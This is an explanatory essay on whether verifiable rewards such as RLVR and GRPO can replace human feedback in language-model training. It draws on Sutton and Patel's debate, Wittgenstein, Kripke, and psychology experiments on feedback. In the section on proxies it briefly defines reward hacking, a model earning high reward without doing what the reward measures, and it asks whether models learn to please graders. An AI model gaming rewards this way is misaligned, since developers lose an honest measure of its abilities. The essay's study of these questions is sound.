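# Learning Signals and Ground Truth: Can Verifiable Rewards Replace Human Feedback?

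## What a learning signal is and what the question asks

A learning signal is anything that changes what a learner will do or predict next. For a pupil, it may be a tick in the margin or the discovery that a sum does not work out. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from them. Its learning signal is a number that the training procedure computes and uses to make small changes to the model's parameters. For years, most of those numbers depended on people, who wrote the texts and sample answers and judged which of two answers was better. Since the end of 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In RLVR, a program gives the score, for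 instance by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running tests on a piece of code. This raises the question of whether such checks can replace what people supply, and the older, underlying question of whether learning needs a standard of right and wrong at all.

### One equation, four ways to teach it

A teacher can help a pupil learn to solve 3x + 5 = 20 in several ways. She can write out the solution, subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 3 to get x = 5. She can let the pupil try and mark the answer right or wrong. She can say which of two attempts she prefers, perhaps because one explains its steps. She can also give the pupil a thick book of solved equations to read. Language models learn from a version of each, starting with the reading.

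This first stage is pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The signal comes from whoever wrote the text, mostly people who had no idea they were teaching anything. At every position the training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss, which training then tries to reduce:

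loss = −log p(actual next token | the text before it)

Suppose the book prints "3x + 5 = 20, so 3x =" and then "15". A model that gave "15" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The loss is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, and 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so adding up the losses gives the negative log-likelihood of the text. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the printed text, so if the book misprints 15 as 16, the loss pushes the model towards 16.

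The worked solution corresponds to supervised learning, which is learning from inputs paired with the desired outputs. For language models this is usually supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as before, but on answers that somebody wrote or selected as examples to imitate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whose work included writing such demonstrations; the resulting set held about 13,000 prompts. Their reason for this training is that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A textbook page that prints one equation may well print another next, and a model that continues the page faithfully will do the same.

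Good demonstrations are expensive, and Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from such comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so its signal came from the reward model rather than directly from people. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues caution that these preferences were those of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

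The remaining signal is the bare mark. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Its roughly 30,000 prompts included 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 competition problems and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test. For a word problem, the program compares the last number in the model's output with a stored answer that somebody had to prepare. A match earns a reward of 10, and anything else earns 0.

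The *Tulu 3* models had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations and preferences before they were trained with the checker, so the checker did not cleanly replace those signals. Its contribution was also modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on grade-school problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) went further by applying reinforcement learning on checked answers to a base model (one fresh from pretraining) with no demonstrations in between.

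### From a mark to a change in the model

It is fairly clear how a worked solution can change a model, since the text to imitate is right there. A mark contains no text. The usual way to make use of it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts one problem several times, and the procedure compares the attempts with each other. For G attempts y₁ to y_G at a problem x, with rewards r₁ to r_G:

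advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

update = (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π is the policy, the model's current probability for each possible output. ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, the direction to change the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The advantage weights this change, so that an attempt becomes more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

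Four attempts at the equation might go like this, with a mean score of 0.25:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 5, divides by 3: x = 5 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Adds 5 instead of subtracting: x = 25/3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts 5, forgets to divide: x = 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Divides 20 by 3, then subtracts 5: x = 5/3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

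The advantages always add up to zero. The update makes the correct attempt more likely and the other three less likely. The third attempt was right until its last step, but it gets the same −0.25 as the other two incorrect attempts. Because the procedure assigns only one number to the whole attempt, every token in it gets −0.25, including the tokens of the correct subtraction.

The last column gives the original method, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division should be dropped because it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Dropping it gives the plain version in the formula above. (Working implementations also limit how far one step can move the model.) In both versions, the size of the update depends on how much the scores in the group differ. Bay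 and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong scores the update is a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores in the original method and by its square in the plain one. With k correct attempts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed.

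If all four attempts score 0, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. If all four score 1, the mean is 1 and the advantages are again 0. In both cases the model learns nothing from the scores. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the KL term, a penalty many set-ups include for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, still acts when the scores are equal, but this penalty contains no information about the equation.

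This is common. A model that solves a problem one time in four will get all equal marks in about 32% of groups of four attempts and about 10% of groups of eight. The share is higher in real problem sets, because they contain many problems that a given model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have all equal marks.

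Learning from marks is mathematically similar to imitation. *DeepSeekMath* writes both methods in the same form. Supervised fine-tuning also follows the gradient of a text's log-probability, with the weight fixed at 1. The methods differ in where the text comes from. A person who writes a solution can show the model something it would never have produced, while a mark can only select among attempts the model already makes. If the model never arrives at x = 5, its groups all score 0, 0, 0, 0, and the checker is useless for that problem, at least until practice on easier problems enables the model to produce a correct attempt.

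### What "signal" can mean

If a die roll instead of a checker decided which of the four attempts gets the 1, the arithmetic would be the same. That attempt would have an advantage of +0.75, the others would each have −0.25, and the parameters would change. The die would therefore supply a signal, if "signal" means something that changes the learner.

Most people would object that the die's marks are unrelated to the algebra. This objection uses another meaning of "signal", something that carries information about the target, which can be measured in bits. A right-or-wrong mark from an accurate checker carries at most one bit. It carries about 0.81 bits if one attempt in four succeeds, and none if the outcome was certain beforehand. The die's marks always carry zero bits about the answer. A full written solution can carry far more than one bit, since it shows which steps to take and in which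 order.

The objector is concerned with the standard that makes an answer right or wrong, which is different from the information a signal carries. Suppose a marker swaps every tick and cross. His marks carry as much information as honest ones, since anyone who knew about the swap could recover the correct answers from them. But GRPO would reward the ticked answers and train the model towards 25/3 and 15, because the marks apply the wrong standard. x = 5 is correct because 3 × 5 + 5 is 20, regardless of how anyone marks it.

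People who argue about whether a system "has a learning signal" can mean any of these, and evidence for one may not settle the others. If training on a reward raised a model's test scores, then the reward changed the model, but finding out whether it carried information about the answers takes a further experiment. Prediction loss is harder to classify. It certainly sets a kind of standard, since the model can give "15" a low probability when "15" comes next. But that standard is whatever the text contains, including misprints, and it is debatable whether a learner that can be wrong about texts can thereby be wrong about equations.

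### Ground truth, verifiers and proxies

Ground truth is the fact that settles whether an answer was right, independent of what the learner or the grader believes. A verifier is a procedure that scores an attempt. Even for the equation, where the two look almost identical, they can easily differ. The answer key may have a typing error. A program that looks for an exact match may reject "15/3". A pupil who makes two mistakes that cancel out will get full marks. The training method cannot detect these problems because, as Bay and Yearick stress, GRPO takes its rewards from the verifier and does not itself determine what is true.

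A verifier does not need to contain the correct answer. In *CPMöbius*, a method for training on problems without labels, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count two things as verifiable rewards: a match with a known correct answer, and a match with the most frequent answer among the model's own attempts. If three of the four attempts above had given 15, then 15 would have earned the second reward. "Verifiable" here means that a program can compute the score, not that the score is right.

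A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, and the two can differ. Whether something is a proxy therefore depends on the purpose. Comparing the last number with 5 is a good test of whether the final answer is 5, but only a proxy for the ability to solve linear equations, which the exercise was presumably set to test. *Tulu 3* offers some evidence that this difference matters even with exact checks. It reports that when the penalty keeping the model close to its starting point was loosened, the average score across the wider set of benchmarks usually fell as the model moved further away. A reward model is a less direct measure still, because it predicts what raters would prefer, and their preferences are themselves a proxy for the quality of an answer. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

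In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. "Judgment" seems too strong a word for what a model learns from a program that checks only the final number.

### Two kinds of human signal

The phrase "human learning signal" has two possible meanings, and what "replace" means depends on which is intended. It can mean what people give to machines, such as demonstrations, corrections, rankings and answer keys. It can also mean what people themselves learn from. A pupil gets solutions, marks, preferences and books from others, but she can also check her answer to an equation without a teacher, by substituting it back in and seeing that the two sides agree.

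Doing without human raters is an engineering choice that a laboratory can test by training one model with them and one without, then comparing the two. Whether a program's scores resemble whatever children learn from is a question about minds, which a benchmark result will not settle. Evidence on one question bears on the other only with further argument. Even if children could learn grammar without correction, a language model might still need raters, and a model that learns algebra from a program's scores is weak evidence about how pupils learn.

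This question contains several smaller ones. Must a learner be able to be wrong, and if so, about what? Can an animal or a child learn from exposure or correct examples alone? When a model improves on checked answers, how much of the improvement comes from the check, and how much was already in the base model? Is one mark at the end of a long task enough to learn from, and does that mark have to be correct? Where no program can check an answer, can human approval or a written rubric replace the program's check without the model learning to please the grader? What can a learner do with a right answer that exists but won't arrive for months?

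## Sutton's objection to language models: must a learner be able to be wrong?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues that a language model has nothing to be right or wrong about. He made the case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. If he is right, pretraining gives a model no knowledge, and a pretrained model is the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning. He gave the argument in pieces as he answered questions, so it is easier to judge with the steps put in order.

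### The argument in order

Sutton says that an agent that learns throughout its life needs some way to tell, in its ordinary interactions with the world, what was right. He says a goal determines what is right. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward, and without a goal nothing is better or worse than anything else. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The slides for a separate talk, Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI*, add "in the world" to this definition, which matters for the next step.

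Sutton argues that predicting text is not a goal in this sense. When Patel proposes next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton replies that tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them, so predicting them changes nothing. He also argues that text prediction produces a forecast of what a person would say, not the model of the world that the person has.

Sutton concludes that without a goal, there is no right thing to say in a conversation, and so no ground truth. He rejects pretraining as preparation for the same reason. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a set of reasonable first guesses for experience to correct. Sutton answers that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so where there is no truth, there can be no prior knowledge.

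Sutton also mentions what he calls an even simpler case, in which a learner predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. He counts the outcome as ground truth too, although the case involves no reward. So by his own account a learner can be wrong without having a goal, as long as its prediction can be checked against what happens later. His premise about goals is therefore stronger than he needs. He needs only the claim that language models make no predictions of this kind, or that nothing happens to them when the predictions fail.

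Sutton gives two conflicting descriptions of the next token. When Patel objects that next-token prediction means predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise, Sutton replies that the next token is what the model should say, an action rather than something the world gives back. Moments later he refuses to call prediction a goal because tokens "come at you" and the model doesn't influence them, which makes them events rather than actions. Each description is accurate for a different phase. During pretraining, the next token comes from existing text, the model cannot influence it, and a poor prediction changes the parameters. In a conversation, the trained model writes the token itself, and its parameters stay the same even if the user's reply is nothing like what it would have predicted. Sutton's complaint that these models are never surprised is true of conversation. But his claim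 that they have no ground truth at all would also have to be true of pretraining, where the model's prediction of the next token can plainly be wrong.

### The exception for mathematics

Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why it did not have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the empirical world has to be learned, whereas working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like planning. In mathematics, he said, a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He repeated the point in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with him and his former student, saying that in games and mathematics we already know the rules that lead from one state to the next. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, applies those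 rules. He thinks nobody has built a system that learns such rules for an unfamiliar world and then plans with them.

This exception weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. If a language model can have the goal of finding a proof, then some of its attempts are right, and we have to ask again whether it has a prior. A checker can only teach a model that already writes x = 5 some of the time, and pretraining may be why it does. If the model writes x = 5 one time in four, that looks a lot like a hint about the truth. Sutton could reply that it became a hint only when somebody added the checker, but the model's parameters were the same before then. What a model writes without a goal may still be useful or wrong, just as a clerk who doesn't know what maps are for can still copy one that helps a traveller, or put a bridge in the wrong place.

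In his follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that nobody could have reached olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch, because the process needed a reasonable prior over human data to get started. He also compares two Go programs from Google DeepMind: AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none. Both were superhuman, and AlphaZero was better. Sutton takes this as evidence of the advantage of experience over human knowledge, while Patel concludes that human data did AlphaGo no great harm.

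Go is probably a poor guide to language either way. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins, so even random play produces different scores. Random strings of tokens would essentially never contain an olympiad proof, so every score would be zero.

### A token as an episode

Patel's other reply is that imitation is itself reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. The episode is one token long, and the model gets a reward according to how well it predicted the true token. A little algebra shows how far this works. Suppose the model draws a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the book and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that the model gave to the printed token, then the expected reward is p, and

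gradient of the expected reward = ∇p = p · ∇ log p

gradient that pretraining follows = ∇ log p

At any one position, the average reinforcement step points in the same direction as the pretraining step, but its size is multiplied by p, the probability the model gave the printed token. If the model gave the printed "15" a probability of 0.5, the reinforcement step is on average half the size of the pretraining step. At 0.01, it is a hundredth of the size. This is because a learner that draws a token and is scored on it learns about "15" only when it writes "15", whereas pretraining supplies the printed token every time. The factor doesn't arise in Patel's wording, because he rewards the prediction rather than a drawn token. If the reward is log p, it is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed.

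So Patel is right that there is no sharp mathematical border, but the one-token episode has no consequences. Whatever the model would have written, the book's next token follows, and the model never finds out what its own words would have led to. Patel's reply therefore doesn't answer Sutton's point about influence. Patel also grants that this kind of reward concerns what a person was likely to say and is not ground truth. He thinks the more useful question is whether learning what people are likely to say helps a model learn from ground truth.

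### What a prediction is right about

An answer can be right about a text, about the world, or about how to achieve an aim, and much of the disagreement between Sutton and Patel comes from moving among these three. Suppose an old railway timetable gives the last train as 22:15, the railway has since moved it to 21:50, and a traveller asks a language model when to be at the station. If the model was trained on the old timetable and answers "22:15", it matches the text but is wrong about when the train leaves. If it answers "21:40", it matches neither the timetable nor the actual departure time, but the traveller gets home. Pretraining scores the model on whether it matches the text. Sutton's "predict and see what happens" tests a prediction against the world, which here means the train's actual departure, while his definition of right as whatever gets reward concerns the aim, which here is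 getting home.

Language models know more under Sutton's own theory of knowledge than he gives them credit for. His lecture slides summarize the theory as "to know is to predict experience". He told Patel that knowledge consists of statements about a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that a learner can test those statements by comparing them with the stream. By that definition, a pretrained model knows a good deal about a stream of text. Sutton still objects that this is the wrong stream. When the model is in use, nobody shows it the token it should have written.

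How far knowledge of text carries over to trains depends on how often the writers were right and whether the facts have changed since. Patel says that he learns biology and history from language models, and that denying them a "world model" defines the term by how one thinks such a model must arise instead of by what it enables. This is a fair point but a limited one, because on subjects that people have described often and well, a system that knows only the text will give the same answers as one that knows the subject. Their answers differ in cases like the old timetable, where the text no longer matches the facts.

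By 2026 Sutton had softened his objection, at least in tone. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to set up Oak Lab, which aims to develop intelligence from experience rather than large data sets. Yet in their conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed says that people can do as much pretraining as they want. Their main objection to the field's approach is that models stop learning once people start using them. The hosts offer a counterexample, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, whose weights do change with use. Javed accepts it as continual learning, but calls it inefficient because it pools data from many users before each update. Updating on one example at a time tends to destroy what the network has already learned.

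Sutton also asked what keeps a language model's knowledge correct, and answered that people made sure it was correct during post-training and then froze it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no truth for a model's prior knowledge to be about, because knowledge only needs to be kept correct if it could be wrong. His answer does identify a real limitation, which is that the model relies on people to apply the standard of correctness, and their corrections no longer change it after release.

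### Rewards from consequences

Sutton's alternative is to correct the learner using the results of its actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contrast "human prejudgement" with grounded rewards. Under prejudgement, an expert judges what the agent proposes before anyone has seen the result, whereas a grounded reward measures the result. A person can supply either signal. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits the agent because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

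Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment. An agent that learned to reason from human thoughts and expert answers might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago, and each time it could have matched its teachers perfectly. People got past each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. An agent with no access to the results would become what they call an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. This is the timetable problem on the scale of a whole civilisation, and it is a good argument that agreement with people isn't enough. It doesn't show that agreement is worthless as a start. Silver and Sutton's own leading example, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving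 system. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver makes the narrower claim that supplying a system with what humans already know leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

However, measuring the world does not settle which quantities should count as reward. A monitor can measure a user's heart rate, but not whether a lower one would be better for that user. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. Silver and Sutton propose to let the user choose. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and combine the measured signals into one reward, so that "improve my fitness" might become some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the combination. Human judgement would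 therefore again decide what the measurements are for. Their list of grounded signals also includes exam results and likes, both of which are people's verdicts. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that such a scheme would get powerful agents to follow human commands or care about human welfare.

### Meno's question

In a speech that The Decoder reported in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system generates options, tests them and keeps what works. Evaluation is the hard part because a system looking for something new has no known answer to check its attempts against.

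In Plato's *Meno* (80d), Meno raises this difficulty after trying and failing to tell Socrates what virtue is. He asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it even if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that people can't search for what they know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to search for.

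Socrates replies with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet. Socrates has him work out the area, which comes to sixteen square feet when it should be eight. The boy tries three feet and gets nine. When he admits that he is stuck, Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy works out that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight square feet. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul was recollecting what it already knew.

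A less exotic explanation is that the boy could tell that sixteen is not eight well before he could produce a square of eight. He knew what condition the answer had to meet and could test candidates against it, which is all anyone needs to solve 3x + 5 = 20 by substituting numbers. Sutton and Javed give a similar example. Speakers have to learn to say "Paris" by trying and listening, because nobody tells them which muscles to move. Javed remarks that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

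So Meno's question has an answer wherever the searcher can test for the thing without having it. But Meno was asking about virtue, which can't be tested by counting square feet, and the dialogue ends without a definition. The boy also had some knowledge before he began: Socrates first makes sure that he speaks Greek, and he can evidently multiply. He learned to recognise a wrong answer by growing up among other people, which is roughly what Patel means by a prior.

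### A diary that nothing can contradict

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument that a learner needs an outside test and can't rely only on its own sense of having got things right. In section 258, a man decides to keep a diary of a certain sensation. He concentrates on it, gives it the sign "S", and writes "S" on each day that he has it again. The sensation has no outward expression, and he can't define the sign in other words. To use the sign correctly, he must remember which sensation it stands for, but all he has to go by is that the sensation seems the same. Wittgenstein comments that one would like to say "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that this only means that here we can't talk about "right".

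In section 265, Wittgenstein considers an obvious reply, that the man can check one memory against another. People do this when, for example, they try to remember a train's departure time by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein answers that this is a check only if the memory of the page is itself correct, and a real timetable could show whether it is. If nothing could show this, the man would be like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

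A language model that grades its own answers may resemble the diarist, but its grades can be checked against a standard that the model lacks access to. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave 86 competition problems to models from two frontier families and found that a model's eight attempts included a correct answer far more often than the model could pick that answer out by its own judgement. Jain could show that the models' judgement was poor because the problems have integer answers that anyone can look up. If Wittgenstein is right, the diarist's entries have no correct answers to check them against.

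A. J. Ayer thought this asked too much of the diarist. In *Can There Be a Private Language?* (1954), he points out that even someone who consults the real timetable has to trust his own recognition of the figures on the page. If every act of recognition needs a further test, no test is ever complete, and if some recognition can stand without one, Ayer sees no reason why the diarist's recognition of his sensation can't. He imagines a Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island since infancy, who invents names for the birds he sees and gets along well without anybody to correct him.

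Ayer is surely right that checks run out, since even an answer key depends at some point on typing that nobody checked. But a second look or a missed train can reveal that someone misread a timetable, even if nobody ever checks. Mistakes in Crusoe's names for birds can also be found, because the birds come back. The diary differs because nothing could reveal a mistake in it, however long the man went on. Wittgenstein supplies the missing connection in section 270, where the man finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation. He can now use "S" to predict a reading on an instrument, and the prediction can be wrong. Oddly, Wittgenstein adds that it no longer seems to matter whether the man recognised the sensation correctly.

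Saul Kripke drew a different moral in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. She says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so that she ought to have said 5. All her past sums fit both rules. Kripke argues that nothing else about her, considered alone, rules out quus either. What we actually do is compare. A teacher credits a child with having learned addition when enough of the child's answers agree with the teacher's own, and Kripke's Wittgenstein holds that talk of following a rule makes sense only against such a background. (Many scholars doubt that this was Wittgenstein's view.)

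On this reading, the diarist's trouble is that he is alone. A language model in pretraining is not, since the procedure compares it with human writers at every token, far more often than any teacher compares a child. But Kripke does not reduce correctness to agreement with a community, which would give pretraining all the ground truth it could need. On his account, agreement decides when we may credit someone with adding, but 68 + 57 would still be 125 if everyone made the same mistake. A vote among one model's own attempts has even less claim to settle what is true, because the attempts share a source, much like several copies of the same newspaper.

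### Mistakes with no judge present

The diarist and the child both think about what they are doing. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how mistakes can happen when nobody thinks about correctness at all. They proposed that a state inside a creature can have a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and that it can fail to perform that function.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske describes a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits because the monarch had fed on poisonous milkweed. From then on, the bird's internal state that responds to the look of a monarch makes it keep away. The experience gave that state its influence over behaviour because of what the state indicates, and so made indicating this the state's function. The next day the bird turns down a viceroy, which looks much the same but tastes fine. The bird has made a mistake, even though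 no teacher was present and it has no opinion about how to identify butterflies.

Millikan explains a signal's meaning by how other parts of the system use it. Her example in *Biosemantics* (1989) is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, sending other beavers diving for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped beavers in the past only when there was danger. It can still mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as the accurate ones saved enough beavers.

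It is hard to say exactly what the job is. Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) discusses this problem using bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets pull them up into that water and they die. The magnet has failed if its job is to indicate the direction of low oxygen, but it has worked perfectly if its job is to indicate magnetic north. Millikan determines the job by what the bacterium needs from the magnet, and so concludes that it is to indicate the direction of low oxygen.

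Neither of them was writing about language models, and treating training as a source of such jobs is a further step. If training does give a model such jobs, Sutton's first premise fails in the form he gave it, since a system can be mistaken without pursuing a goal. But what it can be mistaken about depends on what training favoured. Pretraining keeps whatever lowered the loss, and an answer of "22:15" lowers the loss on an old timetable no matter when the train leaves. This suggests that the model's states have the job of matching text, and would match trains only where texts do. (One could argue, as with the bacteria, that a model matches so many texts at once by tracking real trains, and the theory does not clearly exclude that.) The same reasoning applies to the marker who swaps ticks and crosses. He gives the model the job of producing what he ticks, so by that standard it errs when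 it solves the equation correctly.

A notion of correct may require only a standard by which an answer can be wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. A released model that gives the old departure time meets this condition, and Sutton was wrong to deny it. Learning also requires feedback based on that standard, so that a mistake changes what the learner does next. The bird gets such feedback, and so does a model in pretraining or under GRPO. A model with fixed weights doesn't, apart from what it can pick up within one conversation, so this part of Sutton's complaint holds. Neither the bird nor the model has to understand the standard to learn from it, but understanding becomes necessary when the feedback itself is wrong. A pupil who substitutes her answer back into the equation can catch a misprint in the answer key, but GRPO cannot.

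## Rats, drawn lines and imitation: experiments on learning with and without feedback

Psychologists have long tested what feedback contributes by giving it to some learners and withholding it from others. The results are mixed, partly because "without feedback" can mean several things. Even when the experimenter doesn't report the result, the learner may still see what happened or rely on its own guess about whether it was right.

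### Drawing a line blindfolded

In 1932, Trowbridge and Cason asked blindfolded people to draw a three-inch line repeatedly. They were following up work by Edward Thorndike, known for the "law of effect", which holds that an action with a satisfying result becomes more likely. Thorndike had found that people who drew lines with their eyes closed did not become more accurate through repetition alone. According to Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, Trowbridge and Cason told some people nothing about their lines, told others only whether each line was correct, and told another group the direction and size of each error in eighths of an inch. In the usual account, people who heard nothing failed to improve, those who heard "right" or "wrong" improved, and those who heard the size of the error improved most.

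The blindfold matters because someone who can see her line can compare it with her idea of three inches. A blindfolded person can feel how far her hand has moved, but she has no way to find out what three inches feels like. She could become consistent and still draw every line half an inch too long.

A participant who hears only "wrong" knows that her line missed, but not whether to draw the next one longer or shorter. If she hears "four eighths too long", she also knows how much shorter to draw it. If her error were equally likely to take any of 16 values, naming it would give her four bits of information, while a right-or-wrong mark would give at most one.

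### Judging whether two lines are aligned

Feedback was not always necessary in an experiment by Michael Herzog and Manfred Fahle (1997). Their 49 observers looked at two line segments, one above the other and slightly out of alignment, and said whether the displacement was to the left or the right. This is called a vernier task. Liu, Dosher and Lu (2014), in *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning*, describe the seven kinds of feedback that Herzog and Fahle compared:

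| What observers heard | Did the group improve significantly? |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong after every answer | Yes |
| Right or wrong after half of the answers | Yes |
| True percentage correct after each block of 80 answers | Yes |
| Nothing | No, but individuals varied widely |
| About 65% correct after each block, whatever they had done | No |
| Right or wrong at random | No |
| Right and wrong swapped | No |

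Some people in the group that got no feedback improved as much as those who got feedback on every answer. Others fluctuated without improving overall, and a few got clearly worse. So feedback wasn't necessary for everyone, although the group average suggests it was. Other experiments have found improvement without feedback more reliably, and Seitz, Nanez and colleagues (2006) list several.

Liu and colleagues explain this pattern with a model that treats its own answer as correct when it gets no feedback. This works if the answers are usually right. Suppose each answer shifts the learner a small step towards repeating it. At 85% correct, the helpful steps outnumber the harmful ones by 70 in every 100. At 55% the difference is only 10, which random variation can easily outweigh. The group's earlier experiments fit this explanation. People needed feedback when they trained at low accuracy but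 not at high accuracy, and adding easy trials removed the need for feedback on the hard ones.

The effect of the percentage given at the end of a block is harder to explain. The percentage can't show which of the 80 answers were wrong, yet its effect did not differ significantly from that of marking every answer. In the model, it helps people correct a general tendency to answer "left" or "right" too often. Herzog and Fahle had proposed instead that it changes how fast people learn.

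Random marks seem to have been worse than no feedback for at least some people, because they prevented the improvement that part of the no-feedback group made. People who received false marks improved once the marks became accurate, so the false marks had not permanently damaged their ability to learn.

### Prediction error

In the experiments on lines, the experimenter knew the correct answer. An animal waiting for food can learn without anyone who knows. If food arrives after a light and the animal did not expect it, the food itself shows that the prediction was wrong. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as a rule in 1972. In a simple form it is:

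change in V = learning rate × (λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly one cue, such as the light, predicts food. ΣV is the total prediction from all the cues present, and λ is the value of what actually arrives. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. (The full rule splits the learning rate into one factor for the cue and another for the outcome.) With a learning rate of 0.5 and food worth 1, three trials with the light go as follows:

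| Trial | Prediction before food | Prediction error | Change in V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 0.875 |

The animal learns less each time because the food surprises it less. If no food came on a fourth trial, λ would be 0, the error would be −0.875, and V would fall by about 0.44. The advantage in GRPO has a similar form, with the group's average score in place of the prediction.

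Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking, published in 1969, are the best-known evidence for this kind of rule. Kamin's rats were learning about electric shocks, but Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe the effect using food. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. A sound then accompanies the light, and food still follows. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound. Rats that meet the light and sound together from the beginning do learn about the sound.

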